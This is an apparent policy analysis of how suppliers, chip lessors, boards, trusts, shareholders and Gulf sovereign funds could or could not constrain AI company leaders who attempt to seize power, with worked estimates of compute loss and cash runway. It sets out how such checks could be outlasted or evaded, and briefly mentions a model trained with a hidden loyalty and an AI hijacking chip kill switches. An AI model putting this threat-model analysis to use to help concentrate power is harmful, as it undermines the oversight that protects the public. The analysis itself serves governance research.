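Suppose a company starts the year with 100 units of compute and plans to have 300 by the end. All its suppliers stop deliveries on the first day, and 5% of its chips fail during the year. In the table, the planned deliveries and the failures are both spread evenly over the year.

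| Time since deliveries stopped | Planned compute | Working compute | Share of the plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 117 | 99.6 | 85% |
| 3 months | 150 | 98.8 | 66% |
| 6 months | 200 | 97.5 | 49% |
| 12 months | 300 | 95 | 32% |

At the end of the year the company has only 32% of the compute it planned, but 95% of what it started with.

The 32% matters in a long race because a rival that began with the same compute and kept receiving chips would now have three times as much, so it could train larger models and run more agents. A leader who planned to spend years building factories and robots, as in Forethought's drone scenario, would be at a serious disadvantage.

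The 95% matters if the leader means to seize power within weeks, because after six weeks the company would still have more than 99 of its 100 units. Its leaders could make up for even a full year of failures by turning away some customers. If 25 units were serving customers, as in the earlier example of losing a host, cutting that service by a fifth would free five units, enough to replace those lost in a year.

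The leader can also choose when to act. If deliveries ran normally for the first six months, the company would have 200 units when its suppliers stopped, and about 195 at the end of the year. Each month the suppliers spent deciding whether their suspicions were justified would give the company another 17 units, which the suppliers could not take back.

An AI company cut off by its suppliers might still get some new chips through middlemen. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers are bringing in computers that contain them. An AI company would have trouble buying hundreds of thousands of chips this way, however.

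### How often chips fail

Meta published some of the best data on chip failures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its paper about training a large model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Over 54 days, faulty chips interrupted training 148 times, and faults in the chips' memory interrupted it another 72 times. If every fault had permanently destroyed a different chip, Meta would have lost 1.3% of the chips, a rate of about 9% a year.

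A 9% loss would leave the company in the example with 91 units instead of 95, or 30% of its plan instead of 32%. The true loss is probably smaller, because technicians can restart or repair many chips that interrupt a job, though Meta studied only one type of chip for less than two months, and failure rates can change as hardware ages. Even if 9% of the chips failed every year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after seven years, by which time they would be badly out of date.

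Faults can also slow down the chips that still work. In Meta's training run, one fault could stop a job that used all 16,384 chips, so the run had 419 unexpected interruptions from all causes, nearly eight a day. Meta still kept the system doing useful training more than 90% of the time, and its software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant manual work. A leader who needed a large cluster for only a few weeks could probably keep it running with a small staff and spares.

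### Spare parts, drivers and support

A chip maker that broke with an AI company could also withhold spare parts, software updates and help from its engineers. This would affect hardware already installed, but slowly.

Data centers keep spare parts, and technicians can take more from broken servers, but they would eventually run out of some parts. Nvidia sells racks in which 72 chips share power, cooling and fast connections, so a missing pump or switch could make many working chips useless. Over a year, the company might lose more compute to shortages like this than to chip failures.

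Each chip also needs a driver, the software that lets the server's operating system control it. The installed driver would keep working, but the chip maker would no longer fix its bugs or security holes. The AI company would also have to solve unfamiliar faults without the chip maker's engineers, who know the hardware best. Its own engineers, or its AI, could do some of this work.

A chip maker could in theory write an update that disabled its chips. But someone at the data center would normally have to install it, and a company in open conflict with the chip maker would have strong reason to refuse.

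### Nvidia's rejection of kill switches

A chip maker would have much more leverage if it could turn off chips remotely after selling them. In an August 2025 blog post, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., denied that the company's chips had kill switches or backdoors, after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks (MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025)).

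The post, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also argued that nobody should add backdoors or kill switches to chips, because an attacker who learned to use a built-in switch could shut down every chip that had one. Nvidia's chips run medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI models. Reber compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

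His example was the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found flaws that would have let others tamper with the system, and many users did not trust it.

The security objection to a kill switch is sound, even though Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese buyers and outsiders cannot easily inspect everything inside its chips. The objection is especially serious here because a leader with an AI that was exceptionally good at hacking might steal control of the switch and use it against the government's chips or a rival's. An official who controlled the switch legally could also use it to threaten companies that refused to help with a different seizure of power.

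### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers have mostly tried to track where chips are, to stop smuggling to China. Representative Bill Foster originally wanted to go further, telling Reuters in 2025 that rules should also prevent chips without a proper export license from starting up. That would have come close to a remote kill switch, though a chip already running might have continued until its next restart.

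The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, requires only the tracking. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the 2025 draft required no kill switch and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft also postponed other intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department could choose periodic inspections instead of electronic tracking, and objects that owners could hide chips before an inspection they expected.

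The bill is now close to passing. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott supported the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval negotiators needed to add three chip bills, including this one, to the annual defense bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet voted on the current one.

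Nvidia's trade association called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Foster said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026)). Nvidia did not confirm this. But at the end of November, it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its chip-monitoring software, which can help US officials audit where the chips are.

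### What tracking can and cannot do

The most promising tracking method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key unique to it. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away by cable. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem closer, because that would require a faster signal.

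*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, concluded that software could soon verify chips' locations fairly cheaply. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly already uses something similar to protect its TPUs from theft (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). Georgetown University researchers were more cautious in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026). They judged that such a system would have a manageable but significant cost and would give investigators useful leads, but found serious shortcomings. They recommended combining it with physical inspections and having an independent organization run it to avoid conflicts of interest.

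Tracking could help suppliers enforce a refusal to sell, because they could see when a middleman's chips turned up in the wrong place. It would do little to stop the use of chips already installed. The bill covers chips abroad, while much of Anthropic's compute is in the United States. And in an overt seizure of power, the authorities would already know where the largest data centers were but would need a way to stop the machines, which a location signal does not provide.

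### Chips that need a license to run

Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless someone keeps renewing their permission. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), a paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND, describes a version called offline licensing. Each chip would have a digital license for a limited amount of computing. When the chip had used it up, its owner would need a new license from the manufacturer or a regulator. The chip wouldn't need a constant internet connection, because the owner could get the license separately and load it onto the chip.

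This would give chip makers leverage over installed hardware. If every chip in the earlier example needed a new license after 30 days of normal use, a supplier could reduce the company's compute from 100 units to zero in a month by refusing to renew the licenses. If the chips didn't need licenses, the company would still have 99.6 units.

The feature would have to be built into new chips, but in a fast-growing company these would soon outnumber the old ones. If the company tripled its compute every year and kept all its existing chips, the old chips would supply a third of its compute after one year and a ninth after two. A leader could still carry out a smaller plan with the old chips, or save up licenses before acting.

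Reber's objection applies to licenses too. A thief who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licenses, and a regulator who controlled it could shut down companies for political reasons. Requiring several independent organizations to approve each license would make theft and fraudulent approval harder, but any one of them could then shut down every chip by refusing to sign. A system that needed only some of the signatures, such as three out of five, would reduce both risks. The system would also need hardware that the chip's owner could not modify, even with months of physical access and the help of a very capable AI.

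### Who owns Anthropic's leased chips

Part of Anthropic's installed hardware belongs to AI XPV Platform, a special purpose vehicle, meaning a company set up for a single transaction. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the company borrows money from investors, buys racks of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt. The racks serve as collateral in case Anthropic stops paying.

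Investors led by funds from the asset manager Apollo have committed $34.5 billion, enough to supply Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of TPUs. They pay in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, averaging about $2.2 billion each. If the investors could lawfully withhold a payment after an attempted seizure of power, Anthropic would lose racks it was still waiting for but keep those already working.

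| Notes | Amount | Interest rate | Who is repaid first | Broadcom's guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It must then cover what the A1 and A2 investors are still owed. Quartz (2026) says Broadcom must cover the full balance, while Epoch AI gives a reported limit of $29 billion, a figure Cape Fear Advisors also found in other companies' filings.

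Suppose Anthropic defaulted after receiving all the racks but before repaying any of the debt, and the racks sold for $20 billion. The A1 and A2 investors would get all of that plus $10 billion from Broadcom. The B investors would lose their entire $4.5 billion. The racks might well sell for less, because few companies have the data centers and software to use so many TPUs.

Broadcom therefore has a strong reason to want Anthropic to keep paying. If Broadcom stopped supplying Anthropic and Anthropic stopped paying its rent in response, Broadcom would lose a customer and might owe billions to the investors. The amount it could owe grows as the racks arrive and falls as Anthropic repays the debt. Campbell and Pau, in The Information, called the guarantee a risky way for Broadcom to increase demand for its chips.

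This arrangement could become common. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone plan to use it for more than 20 gigawatts of compute by 2028, for customers including Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Why a right to repossess does not stop a machine

The owner of a leased chip can take it back only if the tenant defaults, and a company whose leaders had seized power could keep paying. If the rent repaid the whole $34.5 billion over five years, it would average $6.9 billion a year plus interest. Anthropic's reserves at the end of September 2026 were more than 20 times that. The lease may let the owner act on other grounds, such as illegal use, but Anthropic could dispute them.

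Even after a clear default, someone would have to physically remove the racks. AI XPV Platform, a financial company that doesn't operate data centers, would need people to enter a guarded building, shut down the racks, drain and disconnect the cooling pipes, and load more than a gigawatt of equipment onto trucks. This could take weeks even if everyone inside helped.

The Uniform Commercial Code, a set of business laws that nearly every US state has adopted, offers a quicker option. After a default, the owner of leased business equipment may disable it on site instead of removing it, and doesn't need a court order as long as there is no breach of the peace. But if Anthropic's guards refused to open the door, the owner would have to go to court and then rely on the police to enforce the ruling. Without a remote kill switch, the owner's fastest way to shut the equipment down would be to persuade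 the landlord to cut the power.

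## Shareholders and lenders

Most of the money that shareholders and lenders supply reaches an AI company long before anyone could suspect its leaders of a plot. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 left it with about $117 billion, enough to pay its compute suppliers for more than a year with no revenue. The public shareholders who supplied most of that money cannot outvote the founders.

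A company's directors can act much faster, because they can dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and investors helped bring him back within five days.

### What investors can do

| Lever | Who can use it | How fast it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dismiss the chief executive | A majority of the board | Hours |
| Replace directors | Whoever holds the votes for those seats | Days in writing, or months at an annual meeting |
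| Refuse new money | Any investor or lender | When the company next runs short of cash |
| Withhold a promised payment | An investor whose promise has conditions | When the payment would have arrived |
| Sell shares | Any holder who is free to sell | Seconds, but the company loses no cash |
| Sue | Shareholders | Days for an emergency order, often years for a judgment |
| Declare a default | Lenders | Days or weeks after a breach |

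These times are typical, but a company's charter or loan agreement can change them. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, shareholders can generally act in writing without a meeting unless the charter forbids it.

Investors can easily sell their shares, but this does the company little direct harm. Anthropic's shares fell back near their $83 offer price on their second day of trading, but this did not change what the company had raised, because investors were trading with each other (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). A lasting collapse in the share price would make it harder for the company to raise more money and would reduce the founders' wealth. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth $19.9 billion at the offer price. But a leader who expected to control a government might not care about the share price.

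A falling share price can do little to people whom shareholders cannot remove, as the case of the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's shows. Its owner, Unilever, had agreed to let an independent board protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and several US states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings from their pension funds. Fortune (2026) reports that Unilever's stock fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months. A critic of the arrangement told the magazine that the board's members "couldn't easily be removed", no matter how much damage they did.

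Even fairly small shareholders can sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects alongside profit. Under Delaware law, shareholders with $2 million of stock in a listed company of this kind (about 24,000 shares at the offer price) can sue directors who fail to do so. A judge could issue an emergency order within days, but leaders who were already defying the government could ignore it.

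Lenders usually have stronger contracts. A loan agreement lists events that count as a default, such as a missed payment or a broken promise about how the company will behave. After a default, lenders can refuse to lend more, demand all their money back at once and claim any collateral. Refusing to lend more takes effect immediately, but collecting from a borrower that won't pay could be as slow as repossessing leased chips.

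Some loans give a lender few early chances to declare a default. Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to help it pay rent on chips. According to Rijo, the 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being due in cash, so Anthropic has no early interest payments to miss.

### Payments that depend on milestones

An investor that pays in stages keeps some leverage because it can withhold later payments. In April 2026, Google promised Anthropic $10 billion immediately and up to $30 billion more if the company met certain milestones (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). AMD promised to pay up to $5 billion in stages, as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips.

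In the listing, Google bought about $10 billion of shares and AMD bought $2.5 billion, and both purchases counted toward what they had already promised. Anthropic no longer has to meet any conditions for that money.

| Investor | Money still promised | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $15 billion | Expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", such as a listing |
| Google | $10 billion | Milestones, including revenue targets |
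| AMD | $2.5 billion | Delivery and installation of chips |

AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* takes the Amazon figure from Amazon's July quarterly report. The three promises total $27.5 billion, which is less than five months of Anthropic's payments to compute suppliers at the rate due over the coming year.

These conditions concern business results, not the leaders' conduct. But Google's revenue targets could make its funding depend on how customers react to that conduct. If thousands of businesses stopped using Claude after an overt seizure and Anthropic missed a target, Google could withhold its money without having to prove that anyone had broken the law.

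### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic separates ownership from control by issuing five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, staff and founders | 49.9% of the general vote, at most | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
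| N | Strategic investors, meaning shareholders that also do business with Anthropic | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |

The general vote decides shareholder proposals and elects the other three directors. The founders hold more than 50.1% of that vote because they also own many Class A shares. Anthropic told buyers of Class A stock that they generally could not affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

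Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the listing, before counting extra shares sold to the underwriting banks, but neither has a vote. If either sells its stake to an unrelated buyer, those shares become voting Class A shares. The buyers would still share the same 49.9% of the votes, so no sale could take control from the founders.

Investors increasingly accept companies with more than one class of stock, a structure that can leave founders with voting control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with several classes also beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three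 years. Founders also keep voting control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX.

### What each body could do to a leader

If Anthropic's directors learned that the chief executive was preparing to seize power, four of the seven could dismiss the chief executive the same day. Dismissal would not physically stop anyone, but it would end the chief executive's legal authority. Banks, cloud hosts and employees would then know whose instructions to refuse, which they might not know in a less clear dispute.

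The four directors whom the trust chooses could dismiss the leader by themselves if they all agreed. The vote would fail if one of them joined the three directors whom the founders elect in siding with the leader. The trust could then replace the dissenting director and the board could vote again, perhaps within a few days.

Vacancies weaken this check. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October, leaving six directors, so votes could tie. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless doing so would be a conflict of interest. A vote on the chief executive's own dismissal should count as a conflict, but a vote on something that helped an attempt to seize power might not.

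Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four founders control the votes of the founders' company, because it acts by majority. A founder who acted alone could lose their board seat if four others voted against them. A founder with three allies would control the general vote, but that vote elects only three directors, too few to prevent a dismissal. If most of the founders cannot agree, their votes are split the way Class A shareholders' votes are. Public shareholders would then briefly have real power, but a plotter could take it away by persuading one more founder. The arrangement ends once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days.

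Amazon and Google could not vote against the leader, but they could use their contracts to withhold compute, which would be far more effective than anything they can do as shareholders.

### Who chooses the trustees

The trust's strength depends on its trustees. Four of its five positions were filled when Anthropic filed its final prospectus: Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees choose new members by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. A trustee who loses the others' support can therefore lose the position within a year, but a coup could happen faster than that.

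Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that trustees have no financial stake in the company. Unlike shareholders, they would not get richer if a seizure of power succeeded. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy and work mainly through the directors they pick. Anthropic must warn them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Training a model with a hidden loyalty would not obviously require a warning.

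The founders have a little influence over the trustees' appointments. The trustees must tell the board's nominating committee before they appoint someone, and Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules would normally keep a founder off it, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that controlled companies, in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, are exempt. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company.

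Shareholders may have another way to remove the trustees' power. The original design, described in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, to protect investors if the trustees behaved badly. An early Anthropic charter examined in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* used thresholds as high as 85% of the voting power. If a rule like that applied to today's general vote, the founders could not overturn the trust with their special share alone, and public shareholders would need the founders' support to do so.

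### OpenAI's foundation and Microsoft

OpenAI also has a body above its board, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of the company that runs the business and can remove them at any time. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors held the rest. Later funding rounds have changed these percentages but not the foundation's right to choose directors.

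This check is less independent than Anthropic's trust. At the time of the restructuring, almost the same people sat on both boards, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. If those directors failed to act against a leader, few others at the foundation could overrule them.

Microsoft cannot appoint a majority of OpenAI's board, but its contracts protect it if the relationship goes badly. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft has the right to use OpenAI's models until 2032, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft could therefore oppose OpenAI's leaders and still have a legal right to use much of the technology, so it has less to fear from a break than an ordinary shareholder does.

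### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, a leader whom investors wanted to keep. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no details. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only minutes before the public.

Over the weekend, Microsoft and several venture capital firms pressed OpenAI's board to reverse its dismissal of Sam Altman. The directors instead named a new interim chief executive on Sunday night. Hours later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman would lead a new research group at Microsoft and that colleagues could join him. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to take up that offer unless the directors resigned. Late on Tuesday the company agreed to bring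 Altman back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

OpenAI's investors sided with its leader before they knew what the board had against him. They had a good financial reason to do so, because the company would have been worth very little if its staff had left. Employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

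The episode is weaker evidence about how investors would respond to a seizure of power. Nobody had accused Altman of a crime, and the directors never made a clear public case for removing him. Investors who saw evidence of a coup might have supported the board, or at least stayed neutral. But directors who discovered a plot early might have only fragments of evidence and be unable to publish them without revealing secrets or warning the plotters. Their first announcement could then look to shareholders much like the one OpenAI's board made.

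Microsoft's job offer was its most powerful move because it gave employees somewhere else to work. A strategic investor could likewise offer jobs and compute to staff who refused to help a leader seize power. Such an offer would matter less if AI had already replaced most of the staff.

### How long Anthropic could do without new money

A private company that regularly raises money has to keep its investors willing to fund it. Listing on a stock exchange can free it from that need for a long time.

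The base offering consisted of 980 million shares at $83, or about $81.3 billion. According to Anthropic (2026), existing shareholders sold 23.6 million of these, worth $2.0 billion, which left Anthropic $79.4 billion before fees. Cape Fear Advisors put the commitments due in the year from October 2026 at $69.8 billion, or $5.8 billion a month. Anthropic's proceeds from the base offering alone would cover nearly 14 months of these commitments.

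Anthropic raised more than that, because it also sold 147 million extra shares, worth $12.2 billion, and $26.0 billion of non-voting shares, the latter to seven technology companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026). After fees, Anthropic received about $117 billion.

Besides its commitments, Anthropic had expenses of about $5.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1.9 billion a month, excluding compute and non-cash donation matching. The last row of the table assumes that Anthropic loses half its metered revenue, as in the earlier example of a mass departure of customers, and still takes in $3.5 billion a month.

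| Situation | Cash needed each month | $79.4 billion lasts | $117 billion lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No revenue, commitments only | $5.8 billion | 14 months | 20 months |
| No revenue, all costs | $7.7 billion | 10 months | 15 months |
| Half the metered revenue lost, all costs | $4.2 billion | 19 months | 28 months |

The longer times are somewhat too long because the commitments grow after the first year. With $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030, payments after September 2027 would average $9.8 billion a month, and the 20 months in the first row would fall to about 17.

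The table also leaves out Anthropic's September reserves of $146.6 billion, which include available credit. If Anthropic could use all of these as well, it could meet its commitments for about 32 months with no revenue. Lenders might refuse to let it draw the credit, but even then it could operate for more than a year without new investment. A leader who planned to seize power within weeks could therefore ignore a threat to withhold new investment.

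OpenAI's investors may have more leverage for now because the company does not plan to go public until 2027. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that investors sent the $11 billion on November 6 and might invest up to $9 billion more. OpenAI had more than $665 billion in chip and data center commitments in July, but it had raised $122 billion in March, so investors' refusal to provide more money would probably take months to hurt it.

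### Would investors lose from a seizure?

The deterrence argument assumes that investors would want to stop a seizure of power because a ruler above the law could cancel their shares. Amazon's stake was worth about $219 billion and Google's about $201 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the listing. But a ruler who controlled the economy and honored the shares could make their owners far richer.

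An investor might prefer that nobody attempt a seizure, yet choose not to resist once one began. Suppose its stake is worth 1 today. If the investor waits, the attempt has a 30% chance of success, and a successful leader has a 50% chance of honoring the shares, which would then be worth 4 rather than nothing. If the investor withdraws, the chance of success falls to 20%, but a successful leader cancels its shares. In either case, the stake is worth 0.4 if the attempt fails. The expected value of the stake is therefore 0.88 if the investor waits and 0.32 if it withdraws, both less than the 1 it is worth without an attempt.

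| Choice | Value from success | Value from failure | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 0.3 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.60 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Withdraw | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.32 |

These numbers are invented. In this example, the investor does better by waiting even if it doubts that the leader would honor its shares, as long as it thinks the chance is at least about 3%.

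The answer changes if one investor can guarantee that the attempt fails by withdrawing. In that case, if acting quickly kept the company's value at 0.9, withdrawing would be slightly better than waiting. A cloud host that supplies most of a company's compute might have that power, but a shareholder with 1% of the stock and no other business with the company would not.

The calculation also assumes the investor owns nothing but the stake. Amazon and Google have much larger businesses that depend on ordinary law and on customers who are free to spend their money. Their executives might also fear prison, or simply oppose a coup.

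Pension and index funds have even more reason to object, because they own small stakes in many companies. Suppose 3% of a fund is in Anthropic and a seizure of power quadruples the value of those shares. The fund gains 9% of its original value. If the seizure also cuts the value of everything else it owns by a tenth, the fund loses 9.7% on those holdings and ends up slightly worse off. But a fund that buys Anthropic on the stock market gets Class A shares, whose holders cannot outvote the founders.

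## Gulf states and other sovereign investors

A state that owns part of an AI company may want things a pension fund doesn't, such as access to the best models or a security guarantee from whoever governs the United States. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar and Saudi Arabia own shares in frontier AI companies, but the shares give them almost no power over the companies' leaders. The data centers they are building could give them more power, but could also supply compute to a leader whom American providers had cut off.

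### What the funds own

MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-owned AI investment firm, has the widest holdings. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that it has stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs the firm. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, an AI company that bought into xAI shortly before xAI merged with SpaceX.

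| Investor | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI, now part of SpaceX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MGX | Co-led a $30 billion round (February 2026), joined a $65 billion round (May 2026), bought more in the November listing | Joined a round at a $300 billion valuation (2025), co-led a $122 billion round (March 2026) | Joined a $20 billion round, later invested in SpaceX |
| QIA | Joined rounds of $13 billion (September 2025), $30 billion (February 2026) and $65 billion (May 2026) | — | Joined a round in December 2024 |
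| Humain | — | — | Invested $3 billion (February 2026) |

Humain's figure is its own investment, but the others are totals for all investors in a round, because MGX and QIA rarely disclose their shares. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that people familiar with the February talks expected MGX to invest hundreds of millions of dollars.

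*From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) gives a better indication of the size of MGX's stake. An MGX spokesperson put the firm's unrealized gain on Anthropic at about $20 billion when the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion. A gain of that size implies that MGX owned about 1.5% of Anthropic if it bought its entire stake in the February round, or just under 3% if it bought it all in May.

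Even if MGX held 3% of the stock and all of it carried votes, it would have only about 2% of a general vote that the founders already control. Humain's position is weaker. It called itself a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI, but its shares then became SpaceX shares. Hancock (2026), in *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*, expected SpaceX to list at $1.77 trillion. At that valuation, Humain would own only about 0.5% of the company even if its $3 billion had tripled in value. None of the three funds has announced a board seat at any of these companies.

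### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Anthropic at first refused money from the Gulf on national security and moral grounds. The American Bazaar reports that the company turned down Saudi investment. But Anthropic could not fully control who owned its shares. When the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX sold its Anthropic stake in 2024, a fund belonging to Mubadala, one of MGX's founding partners, bought about $500 million of it.

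In a Slack message to staff on July 20, 2025, which Wired obtained, Dario Amodei explained why Anthropic had changed its policy and would seek investment from Gulf states. He argued that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and that without this money Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" (Oladimeji, 2025, *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*).

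Amodei acknowledged in writing that the investment would enrich "dictators". The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasts this with his earlier view that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Amodei also worried that investors who might fund later rounds would gain soft power over the company, so he wanted purely financial investment. He still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf because an authoritarian government could use them for military advantage.

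Six weeks later, Anthropic (2025) named QIA among the significant investors in its $13 billion round, along with GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund. Both funds later invested again. According to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*, GIC helped lead the May 2026 round.

Anthropic has less reason to fear that soft power now, because its listing raised enough for it to operate for more than a year without new investors. OpenAI is more exposed to it. In early October 2026, OpenAI asked UAE funds and the asset manager BlackRock for $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which it presented as fixed. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the UAE funds might provide up to $10 billion, about three months of OpenAI's revenue at its August rate. Within three weeks, OpenAI had cut its target valuation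 to $1.25 trillion, with UAE investors and the investment firm Coatue set to lead the round (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*).

While the funds were deciding whether to invest, Sam Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and government services, including permits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Abu Dhabi was therefore already getting useful AI services. Investors could evidently bargain over the price, but no Gulf fund is known to have demanded anything about how an AI company's leaders behave.

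### How foreign-investment review limits the funds

US law gives these funds a reason to stay passive. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments that could threaten national security. It can examine any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. In 2018, Congress extended its powers to some minority stakes in companies that work with critical technologies or hold sensitive data on many Americans. The committee can review such a stake if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to nonpublic technical information, or a say in important decisions about the technology or data.

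A full review can take 105 days: 45 for the initial review, 45 for an investigation and 15 for the president to decide. The president can block the deal or make the investor sell. The committee can also review a completed deal that the parties never reported.

A fund can avoid much of the review by giving up the rights it would need to check a leader. Without a board seat or technical access, QIA would probably learn of a plot no sooner than the public did, and it could not vote to dismiss anyone. The review protects an AI company from foreign governments, but it also prevents those governments from using their shareholdings to monitor the company's leaders.

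A forced sale would not hurt the company's leaders much either, because like any sale of shares it would leave the company's cash untouched.

### Data centers on foreign soil

A state has far more control over a data center on its own territory. Its police can enter the building and its utility can cut the power, regardless of the contract.

The largest of these projects is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster on a campus in Abu Dhabi that could grow to 5 gigawatts. G42, the AI conglomerate that founded MGX with Mubadala, is developing the campus with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Hancock put the cost at around $30 billion and reported in June that the first 200 megawatts should start running before the end of 2026. Humain and xAI agreed in November 2025 to build a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia and to deploy xAI's Grok models in the country, according to w.media's *HUMAIN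 invests US$ 3 billion in xAI ahead of SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

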